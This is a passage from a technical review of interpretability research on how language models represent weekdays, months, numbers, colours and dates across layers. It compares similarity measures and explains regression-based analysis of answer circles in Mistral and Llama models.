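Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 for identical shapes to 2. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, apply RSA and Procrustes at every layer to compare a model's arrangement of colours, tastes, pitches and emotions with human judgements. They first flatten each layer to a two-dimensional map, so their Procrustes score does not reflect differences that the flattening removes.

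Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables of inner products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the linear version as

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X_b^\top X_a\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_a^\top X_a\rVert_F\,\lVert X_b^\top X_b\rVert_F}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) runs from 0 to 1 and does not change when either layer is rotated or rescaled. Some older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, are also unaffected by any stretching or skewing that a linear map can undo. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such measures cannot distinguish two representations when there are at least as many dimensions as data points. With one average for each of the seven days in 4,096 dimensions, canonical correlation analysis would give any two layers a perfect score.

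CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, which is a weakness when researchers apply it to individual hidden states instead of day averages. In the earlier example, style has a variance of 9 and the two coordinates of the circle have ½ each. If the next layer deletes the circle and keeps the style, CKA between the two layers is still 0.997.

Persistent homology detects loops in a set of points. It uses a distance $r$ that grows from zero. Any two points within $r$ of each other get an edge, and any three points that are all within $r$ of one another get a filled triangle. A loop is born when edges close a ring around a hole, and dies when triangles fill the hole. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* gives the example of 20 points sampled from a circle of radius 1, whose loop lasts from $r=0.85$ to $r=1.79$. The longer a loop lasts, the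 more strongly it suggests real structure rather than noise.

Seven points on a perfect circle also have one long-lived loop, from 0.87 to 1.95, but it depends on only seven edges. Variation outside the plane quickly shortens the loop's life. With the similarities behind the earlier table of waves, the calendar circle still holds most of the variance, but the loop lasts only from 1.00 to 1.34. When all the days are equally similar to one another, no loop appears. David and Fomin therefore use persistent homology only as a supporting check. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* describes a failed attempt to use it to find the GPT-2 weekday circle, which probably failed because of how the project sampled its text. Adding sentences helps little if the new points cluster around the same seven places.

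Persistent homology also ignores which day sits at which point on a loop. Suppose the days form a perfect ring in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Compared with the calendar ring, this ring has a CKA of 0, a squared Procrustes distance of 2 (the maximum) and an RSA of −0.5, yet persistent homology finds exactly the same loop in both.

### Measures of position

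Principal angles compare two planes directly. Let the columns of $U_a$ be two perpendicular unit vectors in the circle's plane at layer $a$, and define $U_b$ the same way for layer $b$. The singular values of $U_a^\top U_b$ are the cosines of the two principal angles. Both angles are 0 for identical planes, and both equal $\varphi$ in the tilted example. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have cosines of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance if the states filled the space evenly. Real states are concentrated in fewer dimensions, which raises the chance level.

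The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the entire stream does not change the model's behaviour if the weights rotate to match (*Off-Axis, On Purpose*, 2026). Such a rotation turns the planes at every layer together, so the angle between the planes at two layers of one model is still meaningful. Some turning between layers seems to be normal. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.285, or about 73 degrees, between a concept's direction at the start and at the end of the layers where it forms.

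Principal angles take no account of where the days lie in the plane. If the circle turns by 51 degrees within its own plane, both angles stay at 0, but an old probe now takes Monday for Tuesday. A frozen probe detects this. The researcher fits $P_a$ at layer $a$ and applies it unchanged at layer $b$:

$$E_{a\to b} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert P_a h_i^{(b)} - y_i\bigr\rVert^2.$$

In the tilted example this is $(1-\cos\varphi)^2$. A low error is strong evidence that the circle has kept its plane, its size and each day's position. A high error is harder to interpret because a shift in the average state or a change in overall scale can also cause it.

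Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found this problem in a transformer trained on Sudoku. They fitted probes to tell whether a digit was already present in a row, column or box, and froze them at the start of each puzzle. Accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up. The probes' fixed cut-off between "present" and "absent" was wrong for a fuller grid, but their scores in the middle layers still ranked every present digit above every absent one. A classifier can also make the opposite error of hiding a real change, because it may need only the sign of a score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports an example of this between models rather than layers.

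The probe may also have picked a poor plane. Engels and colleagues took two planes from layer 8 of Mistral and used each to change the named day at layer 6. The model came to prefer the new answer by 2.32 logits on average when they used the plane from their sparse autoencoder, but had almost no preference when they used the plane from a circular probe. The circle in layer 6 was the same in both tests, so the second result is not evidence that the circle had moved.

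The last measure is the share of variance in the circle's plane. With all the centred hidden states of layer $b$ as the rows of $H_b$, it is

$$s = \frac{\lVert H_bU\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_b\rVert_F^2}.$$

If $U$ comes from layer $b$, $s$ measures how prominent the circle is there. If $U$ comes from layer $a$, a fall in $s$ may mean that the circle has left its old plane or that other variation has grown. The table below gives each measure's value when the circle tilts by 60 degrees and nothing else varies.

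| Measure | What does not affect it | What it tests | Value after a 60° tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a new circular probe | Location of the plane, size of the circle | Day is readable | 0 |
| RSA | Rotation, scale, changes that keep distances in rank order | Same shape | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotation, reflection, scale | Same shape | 0 |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, scale | Same shape | 1 |
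| Persistent homology | Rotation, which point is which day | Some ring exists | Same loop |
| Principal angles | Positions within the plane, size | Same plane | 60° and 60° |
| Error of a frozen probe | Anything the old probe does not read | Same plane and positions | 0.25 |
| Variance share of the old plane | Order of the days | Same plane | 25%, down from 100% |

None of these measures can show that later layers use the circle. G. and Lindsey, for example, could easily read the model's uncertainty from their curve, but moving a state along the curve barely changed that uncertainty. The slope was 0.011 on chat text, and it would have been near 1 if the curve had controlled the uncertainty.

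### Chance levels

Seven days can go around a ring in 360 different orders. There are 5,040 ways to arrange them in a row, but each ring order accounts for 14 of them, because a ring can be read from any of seven starting points in either direction. Calendar order therefore arises by chance about once in 360 tries. Twelve months can go around a ring in almost 20 million orders, so a month circle in calendar order is much less likely to arise by chance.

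The 360 orders also limit how low the p-value of a shuffling test can go. About one random relabelling in 360 will exactly match even a perfect circle, so the p-value cannot fall much below 0.003. David and Fomin report p-values of 0.008 or lower for weekdays and below 0.001 for their twelve-item concepts.

The one-in-360 chance of calendar order applies to a single plot chosen in advance. Among 32 unrelated plots, the chance that at least one shows calendar order is 8.5 per cent. With four planes at each of 32 layers, it would be 30 per cent if all the plots were unrelated. Neighbouring layers are related, however, because each inherits the residual stream of the one before. Gupta and colleagues found the days in calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28 of Llama, using the shortest closed route through the seven averages, but these 27 results are not independent. Language statistics also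 favour calendar order from the start, so finding it at a later layer does not show that the layer built anything.

The CKA score expected by chance depends on the shapes being compared. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the score for randomly paired inputs grows with the effective number of dimensions in each representation. With seven days, two perfect circles score a third on average when the labels of one are shuffled. If all seven days are equally similar to one another in both representations, the score is 1 under any shuffle, although neither representation contains a circle. A debiased version of CKA has a chance level of zero, but some small-sample error remains because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a correction for any similarity score, which shuffles the pairing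 many times, takes a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero and rescales the scores above it. A researcher who reports the score of the best-matching pair of layers should also use the best pair's score from each shuffle.

### What can distort a measurement

Hidden states share a large common component, so the cosine similarity between any two of them is high. Suppose each day's state is the sum of a shared vector of length 10 and a point on a circle of radius 1, in a plane perpendicular to that vector. Neighbouring days then have a cosine similarity of 0.996, and days three steps apart still have 0.981. In David and Fomin's data, pairs adjacent in the declared order averaged 0.986, against 0.979 for pairs adjacent in the calendar. The difference became clear only after they subtracted the mean of the seven days' states.

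Other variables can displace the circle from the first principal components. In the sentences from Gupta and colleagues, clock time accounted for 19.5 per cent of the variance and the circle's two components for 13.5 and 11.5 per cent, so a plot of the first two components would have shown only one of the circle's two dimensions. Averaging each day's states over the same set of clock times before running PCA removes most of this problem.

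The result also depends on which token is read. Tiblias and colleagues read their models at the end of the date or time, at the end of the prompt, and at the answer. With David and Fomin's redefined weeks, a large Gemma model still had the calendar order at the day's own token but had the new order at the end of the same sentence. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues could read the day almost perfectly at its own token, but mostly no better than chance at later ones. They tried both the subspace from the day's token and a new one fitted at each position. The new fits could have found a circle that had moved to another plane, but they failed too, so the day was probably not linearly readable at those later tokens.

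## Shape measured layer by layer

The weekday circle appears at the named day's own token within the first few layers and persists there until almost the last layer. Engels and colleagues plotted the top two principal components for all 49 arithmetic prompts, and the plots show a ring at many but not all layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their Mistral example comes from layer 30 of 32, long after attention has copied the named day to the last token.

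The layers without a ring are hard to interpret because the offset can push the circle out of the top components, as clock time does in other prompts. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, so its variance is ½ along each of its two axes, and each extra day of offset moves the state a distance $s$ along a separate line. Seven evenly spaced offsets have a variance of $4s^2$ along that line, which exceeds ½ when $s$ is above about 0.35. The offset then becomes the first component, and the plot shows the circle edge-on, as a line. A slightly stronger offset signal could therefore hide the ring at one layer.

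Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by decoding the day instead of plotting it. In Llama 3.1 8B on web text, their accuracy at the day's own token was nearly perfect from the earliest layers, too high to reveal any later sharpening. A readout that only detects the word "Monday" would also score just as well. The calendar order of the seven weekday averages from layer 2 to layer 28 is better evidence that the shape persists.

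At later positions only a few scattered layers did better than chance, and testing every layer at every position will produce some isolated hits by luck. In the plane of the original ring at layer 28, the seven clusters had shrunk to about a tenth of the radius they had at the day's token.

A later token does come to hold a day when the prompt calls for one. Gupta and colleagues also used 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" At the day's token, they could recover the day perfectly from layer 2. At the position where the model gives its answer, they could recover the right day from layer 2 for only 6 of the 49 questions, one fewer than expected from guessing. Accuracy there did not pass 80 per cent until layer 18, and circular probes do not find a ring of answers until a few layers after that. Even within one model and one prompt, then, how early a concept's shape appears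 depends on the token.

### Shapes that stay the same through the middle layers

Numbers provide stronger evidence that a shape can keep the same directions from layer to layer. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes to read whole numbers from 0 to 999. Given a hidden state $x$, the probe computes a score for each number $r$,

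$$s_r(x)=\sum_k a_k\,(w_k\cdot x)\,\sin(f_k r+\phi_k),$$

and picks the number with the highest score. Each $w_k$ is a direction in the hidden state. The other three parameters set the height, frequency and starting point of a wave along the number line. A readout of the weekday circle is the special case of two waves with a period of seven, a quarter of a cycle apart.

They trained a separate probe on each layer of Llama 3.2 1B and applied it unchanged to all the other layers. The text came from sources such as recipes, maths problems and medical codes, and the test used numbers that were not in the training data. The probes worked well on both neighbouring and distant layers, except the first and the last. In a second test, they trained a probe on all layers but one and applied it to the layer they had left out. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent at the intermediate layers of six models.

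This is the frozen-probe test, which a shape fails if it has moved to new directions. Štefánik and colleagues credit the residual stream with keeping the wave pattern steady. When they probed the parts of each layer separately, the attention block's output had largely lost the pattern and the MLP block restored much of it, so the pattern was steadier in the stream's running total than in the individual blocks. A circle could still shrink a good deal before the probe's accuracy fell. The score has no constant term, so if a layer halved every coordinate, all thousand scores would halve and the same number would still score highest.

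The failure at the first layer matters for weekdays because the theory from language statistics applies most directly to the starting vectors, and for numbers these differ from the middle layers. In the middle layers, the information is concentrated in a few of the probe's waves, but at both ends of the model it is spread over most of them. If weekdays behave the same way, the early layers rewrite the circle before the later ones carry it along.

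Štefánik and colleagues also tested the weekday embeddings more strictly by leaving out one day at a time. In each of six models, the probe placed six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months correctly. The one failure was always the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, it became Sunday or December, so the error probably comes from the probe. They report the best held-out result for each model, which somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy. They did not repeat the test of transfer between layers for weekdays.

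The curves that G. and Lindsey found for uncertainty and surprise also persist through much of a model, although the test was looser. They compared the curves at every pair of layers in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using a Procrustes similarity averaged over eight quantities. In the original model reading web text, layers from about 10 to 60 matched one another at roughly 0.7 or above. In the assistant version reading its own replies, the shape changed abruptly near layer 20 and then stayed stable over a narrower range of layers. The curves for the same quantities can therefore change differently across layers when both the model version and the text differ.

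Curves with different shapes can easily reach a similarity of 0.7. Twenty evenly spaced points on a straight line score about 0.91 against twenty points along a half-circle, or 0.83 if the score is squared, as is common. The score is high mostly because the points come in the same order. Rotation doesn't affect the score either, so the curves may turn into new directions within the stable range. The number probes would have detected that rotation.

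### Shapes that sharpen

Some shapes are weak in early layers and become clearer in later ones. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied quantities that have an order but no cycle: the number of open brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number, rounded down to a power of ten. They used two Gemma 2 models, with 26 and 42 layers, and the 36-layer Qwen3 4B. At each layer they trained a probe on 4,000 tokens and tested it on another 1,000. The table gives the best test score and the relative depth of the layer that produced it. The score is accuracy, except for number size, where it is the share of variance explained.

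| Quantity | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open brackets | 0.54 at 8% | 0.53 at 14% | 0.57 at 6% |
| Table column | 0.98 at 46% | 1.00 at 57% | 0.99 at 44% |
| Indentation | 0.94 at 46% | 0.95 at 43% | 0.94 at 67% |
| Table row | 0.75 at 62% | 0.82 at 52% | 0.80 at 61% |
| Number size | 0.54 at 62% | 0.55 at 0% | 0.69 at 6% |

Table rows are the most convincing case of sharpening. A cell rarely contains its row number, so the model has to work it out from the preceding lines. All three models did best in layers just past the middle. Bassi and Tomar also averaged the hidden states for each row and measured how much of the variance among these averages lay along one line. The share rose from 44 to 74 per cent in the smaller Gemma, from 62 to 87 in the larger one, and from 51 to almost 100 in Qwen. They interpret the rise as the layers constructing an ordered line.

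Their opposite case is bracket depth, which they describe as organised from the embedding onwards because the token itself gives the depth. This is doubtful because an opening bracket has the same starting vector at depth one as at depth five, so the averages can differ at the start only because different tokens are common at different depths. The probe results are consistent with this explanation, since accuracy was at least 99 per cent on the tokens the probes were fitted to and 53 to 57 per cent on new ones. In the smaller Gemma, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 stands apart. One distant average is enough to put almost all the variance on a single line, even if the others have no order. If ten averages coincided and the eleventh lay elsewhere, that line would account for all the variance.

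The same weakness affects the results for Qwen. Its share also reached 95 per cent for number size, where Bassi and Tomar saw no clear order in their plots. The share measures how nearly the averages fall on a line, regardless of their order, and it suits only some shapes. A perfect weekday circle scores 50 per cent, no matter how much noise a layer removes from around it.

The layer where a probe scores best can also be misleading. The number-size probe for Gemma 2 9B did best at layer 0 because the probes at deeper layers overfitted so badly that they did worse than always guessing the mean value. For indentation, the best scores of the three models are within half a percentage point of one another, yet their attention heads read the quantity very differently. Bassi and Tomar measured how much each head's query matrix, which determines what the head attends to, rearranges the distances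 between the averages. On a scale where 0 means no rearrangement, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models. Qwen's strongest heads, mostly in layers 5 to 20, kept the indentation levels broadly in order. A query matrix affects only what a head reads, so these scores do not show that the next layer holds a different shape.

### Shapes that rise and fall

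Singh and Chopra found shapes that are clearest in the middle layers of a model and then fade. They gave four models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B and Qwen3 4B) short prompts about colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions. At every layer, they compared the distances between the last token's hidden states with human data. For colours, pitches and tastes, the human data were judgements of how similar two stimuli are, or records of how often people confuse them. For emotions, Singh and Chopra calculated the distances from ratings of how pleasant, intense and controlling each word is.

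Colours formed a wheel that was clearest in the early-middle layers and then lost its shape. Three of the models followed this pattern. In Qwen, the match with human judgements recovered briefly in the deeper layers and then fell again, and Singh and Chopra have no explanation for this. Pitches had only a weak partial order in the early layers, formed a smooth arc in the intermediate layers and lost it later. Tastes peaked earliest and faded fast, and their profile was noisy throughout. Emotions peaked last and changed relatively little afterwards.

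A shape's score can fall while the shape remains, so the structure that Singh and Chopra call transient may still be there. Their measures use the whole hidden state, so anything else that a layer adds can lower the score even if the circle is intact. Suppose eight colours lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. A later layer then moves every second colour by +2 along a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane and the others by −2, perhaps because they call for different next words. The circle is unchanged in its own plane, and a probe would still find it. But opposite colours are now closer together than neighbours, because neighbours have moved in opposite directions, and the RSA score against the original circle drops from 1 to 0.17.

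The late layers may also sort colours into categories. Singh and Chopra cite work by Lei and Cooper in which a model's representations of the chemical elements lie along a three-dimensional spiral. In that work, the intermediate layers represent continuous relations between elements, and the deeper layers sharpen the categories. A model that put reds in one cluster and blues in another would match a smooth colour wheel less well but would still represent colour.

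Singh and Chopra suggest that later layers specialise for the task, which at the last token is to predict the next word. Having to predict the next word does not by itself remove a ring. In the weekday prompts, the named day is always followed by the same word, "is", yet Mistral still has a ring at the day's token in layer 30.

Fitting a probe at the layer where the colour wheel peaks, then applying it unchanged to later layers, could show whether a late layer cancels the wheel or the wheel only becomes small relative to the growing residual stream. The wheel's radius in the raw hidden states would shrink only if a layer cancels it.

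### Shapes that reach later tokens

A shape can weaken at one token while a related one forms at another. Tiblias and colleagues tracked this using calendar dates. Their prompts described three people in sentences like "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and ended with a cue like "The first person that took a bus was". They scored every layer at the end of the date, at the end of the prompt and at the answer.

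In the early layers of Llama 3.2 3B, the structure was strong at the end of the date. Over the following layers it spread to the end of the prompt and to the answer, but the fit was noticeably worse there. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that shapes are noisier at later tokens because those tokens have gathered more context.

The cue also changed the shape. With a cue about who came first, dates formed a circle at the end of the prompt. With a cue about who was born in a particular season, or about the temperature, the same kind of context produced separate clusters. A circle at the date's own token therefore need not lead to a circle later. By analogy, a question about whether a day falls on a weekend might produce two clusters at the last token, even if the weekdays form a perfect circle at their own tokens.

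The best-fitting layer varied between models. In a task where each sentence gave a starting date and a duration, Tiblias and colleagues fitted a flat two-dimensional sheet to the two together. The fit was best at layer 20 in Llama 3.2 3B but at layer 2 in Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. The models have between 26 and 36 layers, so differences in layer count cannot explain this gap. All three fits were far better than those with shuffled labels, so the early peaks are unlikely to be noise.

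### The concept or the token

Much of the disagreement about depth may come from the choice of token. Gupta and colleagues read the weekday at a word that names it. Singh and Chopra gave each colour as a hexadecimal code, in which six characters set the amounts of red, green and blue, two for each. The last two characters set only the blue, which is low in both the dark red #9B081A and the yellow-green #AAC901. The starting vector at the last token therefore has too little information to separate such colours properly, so the colour wheel can form only after attention has brought in the earlier characters.

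The pitch prompts are a more extreme case because they all end in "Hz". The last token starts with the same vector whether the pitch is 262 or 784 hertz, so its vectors can't be arranged by pitch before the first attention block. The weak early structure that Singh and Chopra report for colour and pitch is partly a result of how their prompts are worded.

The table sorts the findings by whether the token that the researchers read already names the value.

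| Shape | Token read | Names the value? | Pattern over depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named weekday | The day's name | Yes | Stable | Gupta and colleagues |
| Numbers 0 to 999 | The number | Yes | Stable except at both ends | Štefánik and colleagues |
| Taste | The substance | Yes | Early, then transient | Singh and Chopra |
| Emotion | The emotion word | Yes | Rises late, then fairly stable | Singh and Chopra |
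| Date, at the date | The month's name | In part | Strong early, then spreads to later tokens | Tiblias and colleagues |
| Colour | End of the code | In part | Transient | Singh and Chopra |
| Pitch | "Hz" | No | Transient | Singh and Chopra |
| Table row | Tokens in the row | No | Sharpens | Bassi and Tomar |
| Date, at the end of the prompt | Last word of the cue | No | Late and noisier | Tiblias and colleagues |
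| Answer weekday | Answer position | No | Late | Gupta and colleagues |

In most of these profiles, the shape appears early where the word names the value and later where the model has to assemble it. Emotion is the clearest exception, because the match with human ratings peaks later than in any other domain even though the prompt ends with the emotion word. The measure may explain part of this delay. Weekday decoding only requires a state to identify the day, whereas the comparison with human ratings requires it to place related emotions, such as "afraid" and "tense", near each other. A state in the first layer can identify "afraid" perfectly without placing it near "tense".

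The choice of token explains less of the shape in later layers. There, the taste shape fades at a word that names a taste, while the weekday ring persists at a word that names a weekday. The two results differ in concept, model, prompt and measure, so we can't tell which difference is responsible.

A fairer comparison would change one thing at a time. Researchers could present the same colours as words and as codes, and score both with the same measure. They could also indicate a weekday without naming it, for example by giving the date 4 July 2024, which was a Thursday. If a weekday circle then appeared only in the middle layers, its appearance in early layers for the word "Thursday" would be due to the word rather than to anything special about weekdays.

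### Inheritance and use

A layer-by-layer profile cannot show whether a later circle came from an earlier one, because a later block could compute the day again from other information in the state. It also cannot show whether the model uses the circle. Tiblias and colleagues found that better-formed shapes correlated with higher accuracy on their tasks (rank correlation 0.51), but only among the three Llama models that performed above chance. Even that correlation doesn't establish use, since easier questions might well produce both clearer shapes and more accurate answers.

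They therefore damaged the shape by adding random noise to the hidden state at the end of the date in the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, only within the subspace that their method had found. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the subspace had just two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Noise in the found subspace also broke up the circle at the end of the prompt, which is direct evidence that this circle depends on the early one. Later layers still formed a rough version of it, so some information had survived or reached them by another route.

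Noise added at later layers had less effect. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that by then the information has spread to other tokens, from which the model can rebuild the shape. Because random noise destroys everything in the subspace at once, this test shows that the model needs the date information there, but not that the model relies on the circular arrangement. Testing that requires moving a state from one date's place on the circle to another's and checking whether the answer changes to match.

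## Splitting hidden states by regression: how the answer's circle appears

PCA alone does not show the answer circle at the last token. Engels and colleagues found it with explanation via regression (EVR), in which the researcher chooses a set of functions, uses them to account for as much of the hidden states as possible, and then examines what is left over. They described EVR in the main text of their May 2024 version and moved it to an appendix in the final one. Isaac Liao, the co-author who devised EVR, included the early version in a master's thesis, *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), which gives the variance figures for each layer.

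### The procedure

EVR starts with one hidden state for each of the 49 weekday prompts, all from the same layer and token. Written as rows, they form a matrix $H$. The researcher then works through four steps:

1. Choose functions of the prompt, such as "1 if the named day is Monday, otherwise 0". Put their values for the 49 prompts in the columns of a matrix $G$, along with a constant.
2. Find the weights $W$ that bring $GW$ as close as possible to $H$, and record the share of the variance that they explain. If every row of $\bar H$ is the average state, this share is
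$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\lVert H-GW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H-\bar H\rVert_F^2}.$$
3. Plot the residuals $H-GW$ as a coloured grid, with a row for each named day and a column for each offset. The first three principal components of the residuals set the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell.
4. Look for a pattern, add a function that would produce it, and return to step 2.

Horizontal stripes mean that the residuals depend on the named day, and vertical stripes mean that they depend on the offset. Diagonal stripes suggest that they depend on the answer, which stays the same along a diagonal (three days from Monday and two days from Tuesday are both Thursday). The regression takes seconds, and Engels and colleagues note that interpreting the plots takes most of the time.

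Engels and colleagues began with seven functions for the named day and seven for the offset, each equal to 1 for a single value and 0 for the rest. With these functions, the regression's prediction for "Two days from Monday" is the average state of the Monday prompts, plus the average state of the prompts with "Two", minus the overall average. The residual, which is the part of the state this prediction misses, must depend on the combination of day and offset. When they plotted the first two principal components of the residuals at layer 25 of Mistral 7B, the answers formed a clear circle.

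### Why the answer survives the subtraction

The answer depends on the named day and the offset, so it may seem odd that removing both leaves the answer circle behind. Neither publication spells out the reason, but it takes only a little algebra. The values of one coordinate of the hidden state fill a grid of seven rows and seven columns, and any such grid splits in exactly one way:

$$h_{ab} = \mu + A_a + B_b + I_{ab}.$$

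Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $A_a$ is the average of row $a$ minus $\mu$, and $B_b$ is the same for column $b$. The interaction $I_{ab}$ is the remainder, and each of its rows and columns sums to zero. The grid has 49 dimensions: one for the average, six for the named day, six for the offset and 36 for the interaction. Statisticians call this split a two-way analysis of variance.

Now suppose the coordinate depends only on the answer. The seven offsets in Monday's row lead to seven different answers, so the row contains the value for each answer exactly once. Every other row and every column contains the same seven values in a different order. The row and column averages therefore all equal $\mu$. The whole pattern lies in the interaction, so subtracting the effects of the named day and the offset doesn't change it.

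This argument holds only for the complete grid. If a researcher kept just the 31 prompts that Mistral answers correctly, the rows would no longer contain every answer once, and the subtraction would remove part of the circle.

The same split explains why PCA fails at this token. At layer 25, the named day and the offset together account for 81.9 per cent of the variance. The answer circle accounts for 9.3 per cent, with under 5 per cent along each of its two axes. Even if the 81.9 per cent were spread evenly over all 12 available dimensions, each would hold 6.8 per cent and outrank both axes of the circle. Once the regression has removed those 12 dimensions, the circle makes up about half of the remaining variance, so PCA ranks it first.

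Averaging over an unwanted variable, as Gupta and colleagues did with clock times, would not work here. Averaging Monday's states over all seven offsets gives every answer equal weight, so the points of the answer circle cancel each other out.

### Growth over the layers

Liao ran EVR on layers 17 to 29 of Mistral at the last token. The table gives the variance that the named day and the offset explain, the percentage points that the answer adds, and the answer's share of what the day and offset leave unexplained. The last column is calculated from Liao's figures.

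| Layer | Named day and offset | Added by the answer | Form of the answer | Answer's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 94.0% | – | – | – |
| 18 | 95.6% | – | – | – |
| 19 | 96.3% | 0.5 | Circle | 14% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 1.3 | Circle | 24% |
| 21 | 91.4% | 3.0 | Circle | 35% |
| 22 | 89.0% | 4.6 | Circle | 42% |
| 23 | 87.3% | 6.1 | Circle | 48% |
| 24 | 85.4% | 6.8 | Circle | 47% |
| 25 | 81.9% | 9.3 | Circle | 51% |
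| 26 | 78.4% | 10.3 | Circle | 48% |
| 27 | 74.8% | 15.4 | Seven separate values | 61% |
| 28 | 72.3% | 17.1 | Seven separate values | 62% |
| 29 | 70.4% | 18.1 | Seven separate values | 61% |

The answer circle therefore builds up gradually over many layers. A circle uses two of the interaction's 36 dimensions, so by chance it would explain about 6 per cent of the interaction's variance, far less than it does from layer 20 on. The circle's share of the total variance rises about twentyfold between layers 19 and 26. Since variance grows with the square of the radius, the radius becomes almost five times as large relative to the other variation. The percentages cannot show how much of this comes from the circle growing and how much from everything else shrinking.

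From layer 27, Liao replaced the circle with a separate function for each of the seven answers. These functions can fit any arrangement of seven points in up to six dimensions, so part of the jump at layer 27 comes from the change of method. The jump may also reflect something in the model, since extra dimensions help a linear readout tell neighbouring days apart.

Liao's grids also led to two functions that would be unnecessary if the states held only the day, the offset and the answer. One gives each named day its own value, but only when the offset is one. It adds 2.5 points at layer 18, before the answer circle enters the list. With the offset fixed at one, the named day and the answer determine each other, so this function could equally well be an early representation of the next day's name. Mistral makes no errors at this offset, which would fit a separate, easier route to the answer.

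The other is a circle for the named day minus the offset, which for "Two days from Monday" gives Saturday. Trigonometry suggests where it might come from. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles for the named day and the offset, then

$$\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\cos(x+y)+\tfrac12\cos(x-y).$$

A block that multiplied the two cosines would produce equal amounts of the answer wave and the difference wave. At layer 19, the answer and difference circles each add 0.5 points. By layer 26, the answer circle adds 10.3 and the difference circle only 2.3. These figures are consistent with a calculation that first mixes the two variables crudely and then strengthens the useful part.

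Small networks trained on modular addition use a cleaner version of this calculation, called the clock algorithm. It subtracts $\sin x\sin y$ from the product above, leaving only $\cos(x+y)$. Engels and colleagues suggest that Mistral may use the clock or a related algorithm in its late MLP blocks. Liao looked for a small set of neurons that rotates the circle this way but did not find one. Many neurons had a large effect on the answer's subspace, so a clock in Mistral would have to be spread across many of them. The circle is weak evidence for such an algorithm, because a model that divides its prediction between neighbouring days could produce a ring without trigonometry.

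Liao also ran EVR at the named day's own token over the same layers. The named day alone explained 66 to 77 per cent of the variance, and adding the offset raised the total to between 95 and 98 per cent. The unexplained part did not grow with depth as it did at the last token, which supports the view that the model works out the answer at the last token. This result does not quite rule out a weak answer circle at the day's token, because the unexplained 2 to 5 per cent is larger than the 0.5 per cent that the circle accounted for when it first appeared at the last token.

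These results do not show whether the answer circle stays in one plane as it grows, because each layer has its own regression. At each layer, the rows of $W$ for the sine and cosine of the answer are two directions in the residual stream that span the plane of the circle. The principal angles between the planes at layers 21 and 25 could show whether later blocks enlarge the existing circle or write a new one in a different plane.

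### Months in Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B answers 143 of the 144 month prompts correctly, so it gives a cleaner case than Mistral with weekdays. Engels and colleagues conclude that Llama computes the answer at the last token around layers 20 to 25. Liao's figures show most of the growth slightly earlier, between layers 18 and 22. The table gives the percentage points that each function adds.

| Layer | Answer circle | Half-year circle | Odd or even month | Sum of month and offset |
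|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.8 | – | 1.2 | – |
| 19 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 22 | 23.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| 25 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| 29 | 23.7 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 17.7 |

The half-year circle goes round twice a year, so January and July fall on the same point. This circle and the split between odd and even months show that the answer months do not simply lie on a flat ring. By layer 25, the calendar circle accounts for a quarter of the total variance, compared with 9 per cent for weekdays in Mistral at the same layer.

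Liao labels the function in the last column "a+b", apparently meaning the sum before the model subtracts 12. For six months after August, that sum is 14, not 2 (February). The sum determines the answer, so a function with a separate value for each sum can also fit any effect of the answer that the three earlier functions missed. The function's 14.5 points at layer 25 could come from those missed effects, from the sum itself, or from both.

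### Attention heads and the answer

The answer could also reach the last token if an attention head copied it from an earlier position or computed it directly. To test this, Engels and colleagues patched individual heads at the last token and selected the ten with the largest effect for each model and task. They ran EVR on each of these heads twice, first with functions of the named day and the offset, then with functions of the answer added. They report that adding the answer explained almost nothing more for heads before layer 25, and conclude that MLP blocks compute the answer.

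For weekdays, the published values support them. The largest gain in any head before layer 25 is 0.10, from 0.53 to 0.63. This is unremarkable, because six extra functions in a 36-dimensional remainder would explain a sixth of it by chance, or 0.08 here.

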